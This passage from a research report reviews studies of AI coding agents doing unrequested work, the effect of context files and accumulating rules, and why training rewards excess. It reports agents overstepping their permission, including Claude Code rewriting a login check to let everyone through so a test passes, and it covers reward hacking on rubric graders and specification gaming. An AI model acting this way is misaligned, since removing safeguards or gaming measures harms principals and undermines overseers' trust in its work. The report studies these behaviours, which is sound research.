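The choice of product mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent, even though it completed slightly more of the tasks in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. But they had switched off confirmation prompts in the agents, including OpenHands, so it is not clear which part of the product made the difference. Users who leave the prompts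 on could stop some of these actions.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of stating the limits. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one contained a passage headed "Scope of consent", which set out what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models:

| Model | Overeager with the passage | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
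| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The same models that almost always respected a written limit overstepped an unwritten one in roughly one run in six. When a limit is written down, an agent only has to compare a planned action with the text. Otherwise, it has to infer the limit from clues such as a file's name or the purpose of the request. Short briefs rarely list what is off limits, so a developer who tests an agent only with carefully written limits may get far too favourable an impression of how it will behave in ordinary use.

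The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. In the full set of 500, which also varied the style of the request, the number of files and other features, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios that said nothing about limits and 11.8% of those that named them explicitly, a difference that is not statistically significant. Results on the small set were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test of MiniMax-M2.7 without the passage, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. A written limit can evidently make a large difference in some situations, but the results from the full set suggest that it is not a dependable safeguard in all of them.

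The automatic scoring was also somewhat too strict. Human annotators reviewed 50 of the runs and agreed with 19 of its 25 flags, and found no overeager runs that it had missed.

### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions or building in flexibility that nobody asked for.

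According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model can still expand a task by adding unrequested steps or applying its own judgement about what the task should be. Its reports and summaries are often longer than those of earlier models. It also checks its work without being told to, so adding an instruction to verify the result causes too much checking.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says the model occasionally takes actions the user didn't request, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code as a precaution. It also offers a prompt to prevent unrequested tidying at higher effort settings. But it says Fable 5 stays in scope on financial analysis, spreadsheets, slides and documents, so a model may overstep in one kind of work and not in another.

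The evidence on still later models is less clear. Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" among the points on which Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5. Its lists for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 don't include scope, but they cover differences from earlier models, so an unchanged tendency would not appear. Goel and colleagues included Opus 5.5 in their experiment and found that it still left unneeded code in its patches, though less than the developers did when measured by the task's tests.

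Anthropic describes the behaviour but does not report how often it occurs. The descriptions are still useful evidence because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own products, and they cover emails and reports as well as code.

### Excess edits are not the same as over-applied standards

None of these studies measures over-application directly. They count edits and actions but do not record whether the agent was trying to meet a standard. Some of the excess could come from applying one. Added tests would help to meet a coverage rule, and the broad input checks that Zhu and colleagues found resemble items on a security checklist. But a model might also add a check out of habit.

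Necessity precision cannot distinguish a misapplied standard from a necessary one either. Suppose an agent adds labels to the buttons of a public website so that blind people can use it, as the law requires. If the task's tests only check that the buttons work, they pass without the labels, so the labels count as unneeded. An audit log in the room-booking demo would also count as unneeded, though only the log would be an over-applied standard.

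Unrequested actions are less closely related to this report's subject, and some of them fail to meet a standard. In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a test of an administration page fails with the message "unauthorized", and the user asks the agent to make the test pass. Claude Code rewrote the login check to let everyone through. It exceeded its permission by removing a safeguard rather than by adding an unnecessary one.

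The benchmark tasks also differ from a job with a loose brief because most take place in an existing project, whose code shows how thoroughly its developers test and document their work. An agent that builds something new has no such example and must choose the standards itself. It might do more unrequested work in that case, but these experiments provide no estimate.

A direct measurement would need pairs of briefs that differ in one relevant fact. For example, one version of the room-booking demo could use invented bookings and the other real names, or only one version's audience could include someone who uses a screen reader. Experts would decide beforehand which parts of each standard every version needs. The researchers could then count the unnecessary parts the agent met and the necessary parts it left out. They would have to report both numbers, because an agent that ignored every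 standard would get a perfect score on the first.

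## What happens when an agent is given more rules to follow?

The closest tests of over-application compare coding agents with and without a context file, a file of standing instructions such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Its rules apply to every job in a project, from a new feature to a one-line repair, so the comparison shows how an agent handles rules that nobody chose for the task at hand. The parallel is imperfect because an agent that obeys a context file is following its principal's instructions, while an agent with a short brief has to guess which standards apply.

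### What developers put in context files

An agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so developers write down what it should know, and the agent's software gives the text to the model before work begins. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) includes a short example of such a text. The first half lists the main folders and what each one holds, and the second half contains rules, such as a ban on browser code importing anything from the server's folder.

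*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025) examined 2,303 context files. About 76% covered test procedures, 71% gave implementation details and 68% described the architecture, but few had rules on security or performance. Most context files therefore record one project's habits, and experiments with them are better evidence of the effect of extra rules in general than of the effect of published standards such as OWASP ASVS.

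The files also tend to grow. Ghimire and Damian cite research showing that developers rarely delete old instructions, and that 74% of the instructions in popular projects come without a stated reason. An agent that doesn't know why a rule exists will find it hard to tell when the rule serves no purpose. Some rules also describe the project incorrectly. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and found that the project's code already broke 33 of them when developers wrote them. An agent that reads such a rule has to decide whether to apply it only to new code or also to fix the old code.

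### Higher costs without more solved tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured how context files affect an agent's success and costs. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The projects in SWE-bench Lite are popular and have no context files, so the researchers also built CTXBENCH, a benchmark of 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file.

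They tested four pairings of agent and model under three conditions: with no context file, with a file that the agent's own model had generated using the product's recommended command, and with the developers' own file. The third condition was possible only on CTXBENCH. The table shows the share of CTXBENCH tasks that each pairing solved.

| Agent and model | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
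|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Machine-written files lowered the average success rate by about 2 percentage points on CTXBENCH and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change is statistically significant. They also raised the cost per task by 23% and 20% respectively, and these increases are too consistent to be chance. The developers' files raised costs by about 19% and the success rate by 2.4 points, though the change in success rate is not statistically significant.

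Agents succeeded more often with the developers' files than with the machine-written ones, by about 4 points (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, because the other three comparisons of success rates were not significant. The machine-written files probably did worse because they mostly repeat what the agent can read elsewhere in the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation, the machine-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files.

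The agents cost more to run because they followed the instructions in the context file. With a file, they ran more tests, searched more, and read and wrote more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times if it didn't. GPT-5.2 also did 14% to 22% more reasoning before it acted, depending on the benchmark and the type of file.

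Agents follow instructions less reliably when the instructions ask for more than using a named tool. *ZORO* (2026) found that in ordinary AI-assisted programming, agents followed 59% of rules about how to write code but only 35% of rules about the working process. They also tended to follow rules literally and miss what the developer meant.

The success rates in the table count a task as solved if the tests passed, but tests rarely check whether code follows a project's conventions. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave agents additional requirements based on real reviewers' comments, and 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests violated them. A context file could therefore improve how well code fits a project without affecting the success rate. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) measured both outcomes. When agents received a project's norms, their functional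 success on 121 tasks rose by 6 to 9 points, depending on the model, but none of these gains was significant. Solutions that passed the tests and also met the norms remained rare.

So the extra 20% brings no detectable benefit to a principal who wants only working code, though it may be worthwhile to one who cares about the project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements the agent cannot find in existing documentation.

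### Which instructions cost the most

To find out where the money went, Gloaguen and colleagues removed one category of instruction at a time from the machine-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again:

| Category removed | Cost per task, CTXBENCH | Cost per task, SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.47 | $0.33 |
| How to test | $0.37 | $0.28 |
| Which tools to use | $0.48 | $0.27 |
| Overview of the code | $0.40 | $0.30 |

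Testing instructions were the most expensive category overall. Removing them cut costs by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, and both savings were significant. Removing the instructions on tools saved a significant amount only on SWE-bench Lite, and the savings from removing the overview could be due to chance. None of these removals significantly changed the success rate.

The length of a context file had no clear effect on cost, so most of the cost seems to come from the work the instructions require. A developer who condenses a page of testing rules into one strict sentence may save almost no money. The 90% coverage rule in the room-booking demo is one line long, but meeting it could easily take more work than writing the booking program.

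*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) separated the categories more systematically, but in an artificial setting. It used five tiny Python libraries and five categories of instruction, such as descriptions of functions, testing and steps for rebuilding the library. For each of the 31 possible combinations of categories, an agent studied the library and wrote a context file. An agent using the same model then tried to rebuild the library from that file alone. GPT-5.4 produced a library that passed all the original tests in 13% of attempts, and the smaller model Gemma 4 never did. Files with more categories did not reliably produce better libraries, and the best results came from files with one to three categories.

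Polandra and colleagues report token use for writing the context file, so their figures cannot be compared with those in the table. The number of categories in the file was a poor predictor of token use. For one library, GPT-5.4 used about 856,000 tokens to write a file on implementation details alone and 889,000 for a file with four categories. Each model made only one attempt at each combination of categories per library, so small differences between categories mean little.

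### Rules that save work

Some context files reduce the tokens and time an agent uses. Lulla and colleagues, in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), found that with such a file the mean output per task fell from 5,745 tokens to 4,591 and the mean time from 163 seconds to 130, both drops of about 20%. Gloaguen and colleagues, by contrast, measured an increase in cost.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to resolve the contradiction by testing two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on the same projects. The 288 evaluated runs covered 17 tasks from three Python projects, and both agents attempted 15 of the tasks. Some runs had no context, some had the full AGENTS.md file in the prompt, and the rest had a hint that the agent could open files on particular topics when it needed them.

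| Agent | No context | Full file | Files on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Khatri estimates that it would detect even a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. Khatri also looked at attempts that narrowly failed and found errors of design and execution that no fact in a context file would have prevented. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it instead wrote code that tried again after a failure.

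The context did change how Claude Code worked on one project, a compiler called opshin. Its developers warn in AGENTS.md that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without context, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with files available on demand. It also finished about 24% sooner with either kind of context. Khatri calls this finding exploratory. It comes from a handful of tasks, the trend could be due to chance, and Codex took about as long with context as without.

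If the effect is real, it fits the results on testing instructions better than it first appears to. Instructions on how to test led agents to run more tests. The opshin developers stated what resources a test run uses, which the agent could weigh against the benefit in each task. Such facts help an agent decide how strictly to apply a rule.

Prohibitions may help for a similar reason. A rule such as "do not refactor unrelated code" reduces the agent's work, while most rules about testing or documentation increase it. Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Zhang and others in which the most useful rules were negative ones like this. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, and adds that randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had selected.

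### What happens as requirements accumulate

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, added requirements step by step, whereas a context file adds many instructions at once. They asked agents to build a backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and handles its data. All 80 new-build tasks specified the same behavior for the finished program, but they differed in which of eight web frameworks the agent had to use and how many structural requirements it had to meet.

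At level 0 the agent only had to use the given framework. Levels 1 to 3 added requirements such as a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it. Every level used the same behavioural tests, and a run that broke a structural requirement scored zero.

GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen3-235B and Devstral-Small attempted all 80 tasks. GPT-5.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 attempted only 16, to limit costs. The models worked inside two agent programs, OpenHands and the simpler Mini-SWE-Agent. The table shows the average share of test checks passed on the full set. It leaves out Devstral-Small, whose scores were close to zero.

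| Model and agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, Mini-SWE-Agent | 29.6% | 10.7% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, OpenHands | 26.2% | 17.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

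The more capable combinations lost 30 percentage points on average between level 0 and level 3. Without the penalty for breaking a structural requirement, the average loss was still 28 points. The agents largely obeyed the requirements, but their programs worked less well. Even MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, which passed 78.6% of the checks at level 3, produced a program that passed all of them in only 8.3% of runs.

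Dente and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement. Requiring the database PostgreSQL lowered the score by 19 points, requiring SQLite lowered it by 14, and requiring a layered architecture lowered it by 9. Requiring either of the two libraries for database access lowered it by 1.5 points or less, which is within the margin of error.

The database results overstate how much rules themselves hurt an agent's performance. A program that has to work with a particular database has more that can go wrong, so some of the failures come from the job being harder. The layered architecture is a better example of a standard, because it governs how the code is organised without changing what users see. Imposing it on the room-booking demo would tidy code that the principal will delete in a few days, and might break the bookings.

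The researchers used the remaining 20 tasks to check whether agents also struggle in existing projects. They removed features from finished programs that already had a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and a database library, and asked agents to restore them. The agents had to work out the conventions from the code. GPT-5.2 did best, succeeding completely in 50% of attempts in one agent program and 55% in the other, while Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 17% and 13%. These tasks had no version with fewer requirements, so the results cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the requirements.

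Current agents are stronger than the ones in this study and would probably score higher at every level. It is unclear whether they would also lose fewer points as requirements accumulate.

### How small failure rates combine

Simple arithmetic explains why an agent that handles single requirements well can still fail at a long list. Suppose it meets each requirement 95% of the time, and failing one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. The chance that it meets all n requirements is then 0.95ⁿ:

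| Requirements | Chance of meeting all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

For a 90% chance of meeting all 20, the agent would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures are independent. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and a program checked the results. The failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met every requirement less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three requirements or fewer. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment by Eliav in which almost every answer from five models broke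 at least one rule once there were 80.

The assumption doesn't always hold. Requirements can interfere with each other. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints that are harmless alone can badly damage the code when combined, though only in some models. Requirements can also overlap, so that one mistake violates several of them, which makes the chance of meeting them all higher than the formula predicts. An agent that can run an automatic check and correct its mistakes should also do better than a model that writes a text in one go.

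For over-application, the table is too pessimistic in one respect. It counts every missed requirement as a failure, but a principal loses nothing if the agent fails at an audit log that nobody needed. Unneeded requirements do harm if they make the agent worse at the necessary ones, and Vasileva found evidence of this. Each additional requirement reduced the average success rate on a single requirement to 92.2% of its previous value:

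s(k) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

With three requirements, models meet an average of 61% of them. If someone adds nine more that the job doesn't need, the average falls to 29%, and models meet fewer of the three necessary ones too. Models vary widely, however. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 97.7% of its success rate with each added requirement, so nine extra would reduce it by only about a fifth. These figures come from writing puzzles and may not carry over to an agent's usual work.

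### Anthropic's shorter system prompt

A system prompt is the text that a product's developer places before every conversation, so its rules apply to every job. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

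The old prompt contained firm rules, such as writing no comments by default and creating no planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic had added such rules to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models, though it knew they were wrong for some requests. They could also conflict with other instructions. In records of its staff using Claude Code, the company found single requests that included instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so. The new prompt replaces the rule on comments with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code.

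The report is good evidence that recent models don't need most of those instructions to do well on Anthropic's coding evaluations. It also agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that removing a category of instruction rarely affects success. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say its new models have better judgement, but it would also suffer if it weakened its own product.

The result is much weaker evidence that agents need fewer rules in general. Anthropic published no data, so outsiders cannot tell what the evaluations covered or how large a loss they would have detected. If the evaluations mainly check whether code works, they would miss violations of a project's conventions, like the 221 in *SWE-Gate*. Anthropic also kept some of the text, such as its guidance on verification and code review, which it moved into separate files that the agent opens when a task needs them. The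 result therefore supports loading rules when they are relevant at least as much as it supports deleting them.

It also does not show whether the change reduced unrequested work. The ban on unrequested planning documents was itself a limit on gold-plating, and Anthropic does not report how often Claude Code has created such documents since the ban was removed.

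## Why do agents add requirements nobody asked for?

Standing instructions cause some unrequested work, but Zhu and colleagues found that agents also do it on small repairs when the prompt asks only for a fix. Part of the tendency must therefore already be in the model. AI companies publish little about how they train their agents, so most evidence on the causes comes from small open models that researchers trained themselves.

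### Grading that never deducts for excess

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer that a grader scores highly. A mathematics problem has a correct result to check against. Advice and reports don't, so developers often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a second language model judge which of them an answer meets. The usual score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

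R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on jobs like the room-booking demo, using a rubric of ten items worth 0.1 each. Six concern the booking itself, such as preventing two people from booking the same room for the same hour. The other four require a login, an audit log, 90% test coverage and an accessibility report.

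| Program | Booking items met | Other items met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking works, no extras | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Booking works, all four extras | 6 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Allows double bookings, all four extras | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |

The principal would want the first program and could not use the third, but training favours the third over the first.

The model does not see the rubric while it works, but this hardly weakens the incentive. Let p be the probability that a particular extra is on the rubric. Adding it gains 0.1p on average and leaving it out gains nothing, so adding is the better policy even if p is 1%. If the grader deducted an amount c for every extra that is not on the rubric, the average gain would be 0.1p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p > c / (0.1 + c). With c = 0.1, an extra would have to be more likely than not to be on the rubric. With c = 0.025, a 20% chance would be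 the break-even point. (Every extra also carries some risk of breaking the rest of the program, so the incentive has limits even without a deduction.)

Real rubrics are similarly lopsided. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or about things to leave out carried 8.6%. The researchers point out that people can list what a good answer contains, but can hardly list all the ways an answer can be bloated or misleading.

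They also trained a model on medical questions with such rubrics. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while relevance fell by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the model with more balanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

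*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause by training the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the weighted sum. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in text.

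The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion but grouped related ones, counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main problem.

They also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. The last column shows a version in which each group of criteria also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points.

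| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, adding a needless test or leaving out a key recommendation changed the reward no more than a paraphrase did, which was about one point. Training with failure clauses raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The harm also depends on the kind of task. In creative writing and general dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum.

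*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. The model then gains less from fixed templates, such as a bulleted summary at the top of every answer. But by the arithmetic above, the incentive to add things would remain, because the model still never loses points for an unneeded item.

The clearest result for code comes from *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. One reward depended only on correctness, and the other also penalised large edits once enough of the model's attempts were correct. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A repair counts as minimal if it is no larger than the reference fix.

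| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and minimal | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding only correctness made the model better at repairing programs but much worse at leaving code that didn't need repair unchanged. The penalty reversed the second effect without reducing correctness.

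An older explanation is that graders prefer long answers. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), researchers found in 2023 that reward models, trained to predict human ratings, gave longer answers higher scores even when the additional text didn't help. Newer graders don't all share this preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had five reward models choose between correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was long and 49.5% when it was short. The other four did better when the correct solution was short. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judge models still favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones.

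Penalising length can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. A developer who penalises large patches should therefore check whether the agent starts to leave out code that the job needs.

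Experiments have shown that grading without deductions causes excess in small open models. For commercial agents, the evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues decided in advance that if less than 15% of the unneeded edits were left over from debugging, they would treat this as evidence of causes in training. For code, the share was far below 15%. This finding does not identify which part of training is responsible, and none of these experiments tested whether such grading leads agents to over-apply professional standards.

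### Omissions attract more blame than extras

The eight colleagues will notice if the demo lets two people book the same room, but probably nobody will notice a needless audit log, and anyone who does may take it as a sign of care. A reviewer with a checklist can spot a missing log, but to recognise an unneeded one they have to know that the bookings are invented and that the principal will delete the program.

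This could affect training, because the people and models who rate answers are also reviewers. If they penalise a missing requirement nine times as heavily as an unneeded one, a model gains on average by adding any requirement with more than a 10% chance of being needed.

This explanation of what agents do is conjecture. Automatic grading can also fail to penalise unneeded additions, since an oversized repair can pass every test and a needless medical test did not lower the weighted sum. But neither fact shows how raters assign blame. Some models in *Judging the Judges* marked down answers that contained filler, though filler is easier to recognise as unnecessary than a working audit log. To test the idea directly, researchers could show raters programs with one missing or one unneeded element and compare how much each lowers the rating. They could then tell the raters what the program is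 for and see whether the difference shrinks.

### Someone else pays for the extra work

An agent loses nothing by adding a feature nobody asked for, whereas a contractor who did so for free would lose an afternoon. The burden, which includes reviewing the extra work, falls on the principal. Zhu and colleagues had three developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear verdict, the developers found the repair with less excess easier to review. Much of the principal's burden arises only after a grader has scored the work, so an ordinary training score leaves it out.

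The evidence for this cause is indirect. Ke and colleagues showed that penalizing edits during training reduces them, but not that a finished agent ignores the downsides of extra work because they fall on others. Anthropic says that at higher effort settings, which let the model think more, Claude Fable 5 can gather information and deliberate beyond what routine work needs. This fits the explanation, but Anthropic gives no figures, and Zhu and colleagues found that more reasoning increased excess in some models and reduced it in others.

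Most of the unneeded code that agents wrote was already part of their first working solution. Goel and colleagues cut 3,031 patches back to the moment when the agent's own tests first passed. The number of separate code changes fell only from 7,419 to 7,269, and the share of needed code barely changed. If agents added extras simply because they had spare time and no reason to save it, many of the extras should have appeared after that point.

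### Instructions written for weaker models

Developers often keep their prompts when they switch to a newer model. Many old prompts tell the model to check its work because earlier models often didn't. Claude Opus 5 does this without being told, so these instructions make it check too much. Anthropic's examples include instructions to add a final verification step to every non-trivial task and to have a second agent review the result. Anthropic says removing such instructions saves tokens "with no loss in quality". The same applies to software around the model that adds separate checking steps.

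In these cases someone did ask for the extra work, but they wrote the instruction for a different model. The principal in the room-booking demo may never have seen that instruction, and would notice only that a small job took a long time.

This evidence is also indirect, because Anthropic reports the effect from its own testing without publishing data. Its advice also differs between models. For Fable 5, Anthropic warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make results worse, but it recommends explicit verification on long jobs. Following instructions thoroughly can also make a model do too little. If a code review prompt tells Opus 5 to report only serious problems, the model may take this literally and leave out other problems it found.

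### Why people over-specify software

People also add unneeded features, and a series of experiments has tested why. *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development* (Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink, 2013) examined one possible cause, the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. In the study, 75 engineering students received a plan for software that makes a robot build three towers from blocks. Two instructors had independently judged five of the 16 proposed features unnecessary. The students estimated the time for each feature, learned that the project would last 18 hours, and chose which features to include.

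Half of them played developers on the project and half played consultants. Half of each group saw how long similar features had taken in the past, a total of 43.5 hours for the whole list.

| Role | Past times shown | Estimate for all 16 features | Unneeded features included, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | 17.7 hours | 3.61 |
| Developer | Yes | 25.4 hours | 2.37 |
| Consultant | No | 17.8 hours | 1.53 |
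| Consultant | Yes | 31.0 hours | 1.11 |

Students who weren't shown the past times thought, on average, that the whole list would fit into 18 hours, so adding an unneeded feature didn't seem to push anything else out. Underestimating time cannot be the whole explanation, because consultants made almost the same estimate as developers but included fewer than half as many unneeded features. Ignorance doesn't explain the result either, since in a separate group of ten students, an average of seven recognised each unneeded feature as unnecessary. *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?* (Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink, 2016) likewise found that seeing past times and taking a consultant's role reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

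Developers may also overvalue features they regard as their own. People tend to overvalue what they own (the endowment effect), what they have designed (the I-designed-it-myself effect) and what they have built (the IKEA effect). *Over-Requirement in Software Development* (Shmueli, Fink and Pliskin, 2012) found that people valued a nice-to-have feature more after writing its specification. *Explaining over-requirement in software development projects* (2015) confirmed all three effects in an experiment with over 200 participants.

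Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016), in *The Dark Side of Emotional Involvement in Software Development*, tried to separate the three. They had 84 students rank nine features of a banking program by importance. Each student then took responsibility for a feature, specified a feature, and put the scrambled lines of a feature's code in order. For each task, the student was randomly assigned either an unneeded expense report or a different feature. Finally, the students heard that management wanted to shrink the project, and they ranked the features again.

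The expense report started in seventh place, and students who had worked on it in at least one task later ranked it fourth, though their average ranking of it rose by only about three quarters of a place. The experiment is better evidence for a general effect of ownership than for three separate effects. Students who had assembled the report's code moved it up by 0.66 places, but those who had assembled the other feature's code moved it up by 0.57, perhaps because most of them had worked on the report in another task.

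### Which of these biases could a language model have?

Agents could also show the planning fallacy, because models learn from text in which people make optimistic plans. An agent might also estimate its own working time correctly but overlook the time its principal will need to review and maintain what it adds. Researchers could test this by showing an agent how long people spent on that work for similar additions, much as the students saw past development times.

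The ownership biases are less likely to carry over to models in their human form. Psychologists explain the IKEA effect partly by feelings of pride and competence, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model has them. A model could still imitate how people defend their own work, which might be why models kept most of the unneeded code when Goel and colleagues asked them to review their own patches. We could attribute this to ownership only if the same model removed more code from the same patch when told that someone else wrote it. Even then, ownership would mainly explain why models keep unneeded code rather than why they add it, since most of it was there from the first working version.

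The researchers also list motives from earlier literature. One is developers' professional interest in new technology, which has no obvious counterpart in a model. Developers also add functions just in case, especially when they don't know which features will matter, and an agent with a short brief is in the same position.

Researchers could easily test whether the difference between developers and consultants also appears in agents. They could use the prompt to assign an agent one role or the other before it decides what to include.

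### Gaming the measure or misreading the brief?

An agent that over-applies standards might be engaged in specification gaming, which means satisfying the measure it is judged by while missing the purpose behind that measure. Or it might be trying to serve the principal but misjudging what the brief requires. A clearer brief can correct a misreading, but if the agent is gaming a measure, someone has to change the measure.

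The training experiments fit the first description. Mahmoud and colleagues call their result reward hacking because the score rose while the quality of the answers fell. For finished models, Zhu and colleagues favour an explanation closer to misreading, in which the model frames the task wrongly and acts as if the user had asked for robust code in general. This would explain why asking the model to preserve the original code reduced the excess. They also found that training a small add-on to the model was enough to teach minimal repair, which suggests that models can make small edits but don't prefer them.

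The same model can game a measure during training and later misread a brief when doing real work. For example, it may earn points for audit logs during training, then add one to a job with no grader because it has learned that such programs have logs.

Several tests could help to tell the two apart in a finished agent:

| Test | If the agent misreads the brief | If the agent games a measure |
|---|---|---|
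| Ask beforehand which standards the job needs | It names the audit log | It leaves out the log, then builds one |
| State why the job needs no log | It stops adding the log | It adds the log if it expects credit |
| Inspect the extras | They work properly | Many are hollow, such as a log that records nothing |

The evidence on the last test is mixed. Most of the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues examined changed what the program did, and many of the added tests caught bugs, so these extras had real effects. In the medical experiment, however, just naming an item earned 7.3 points.

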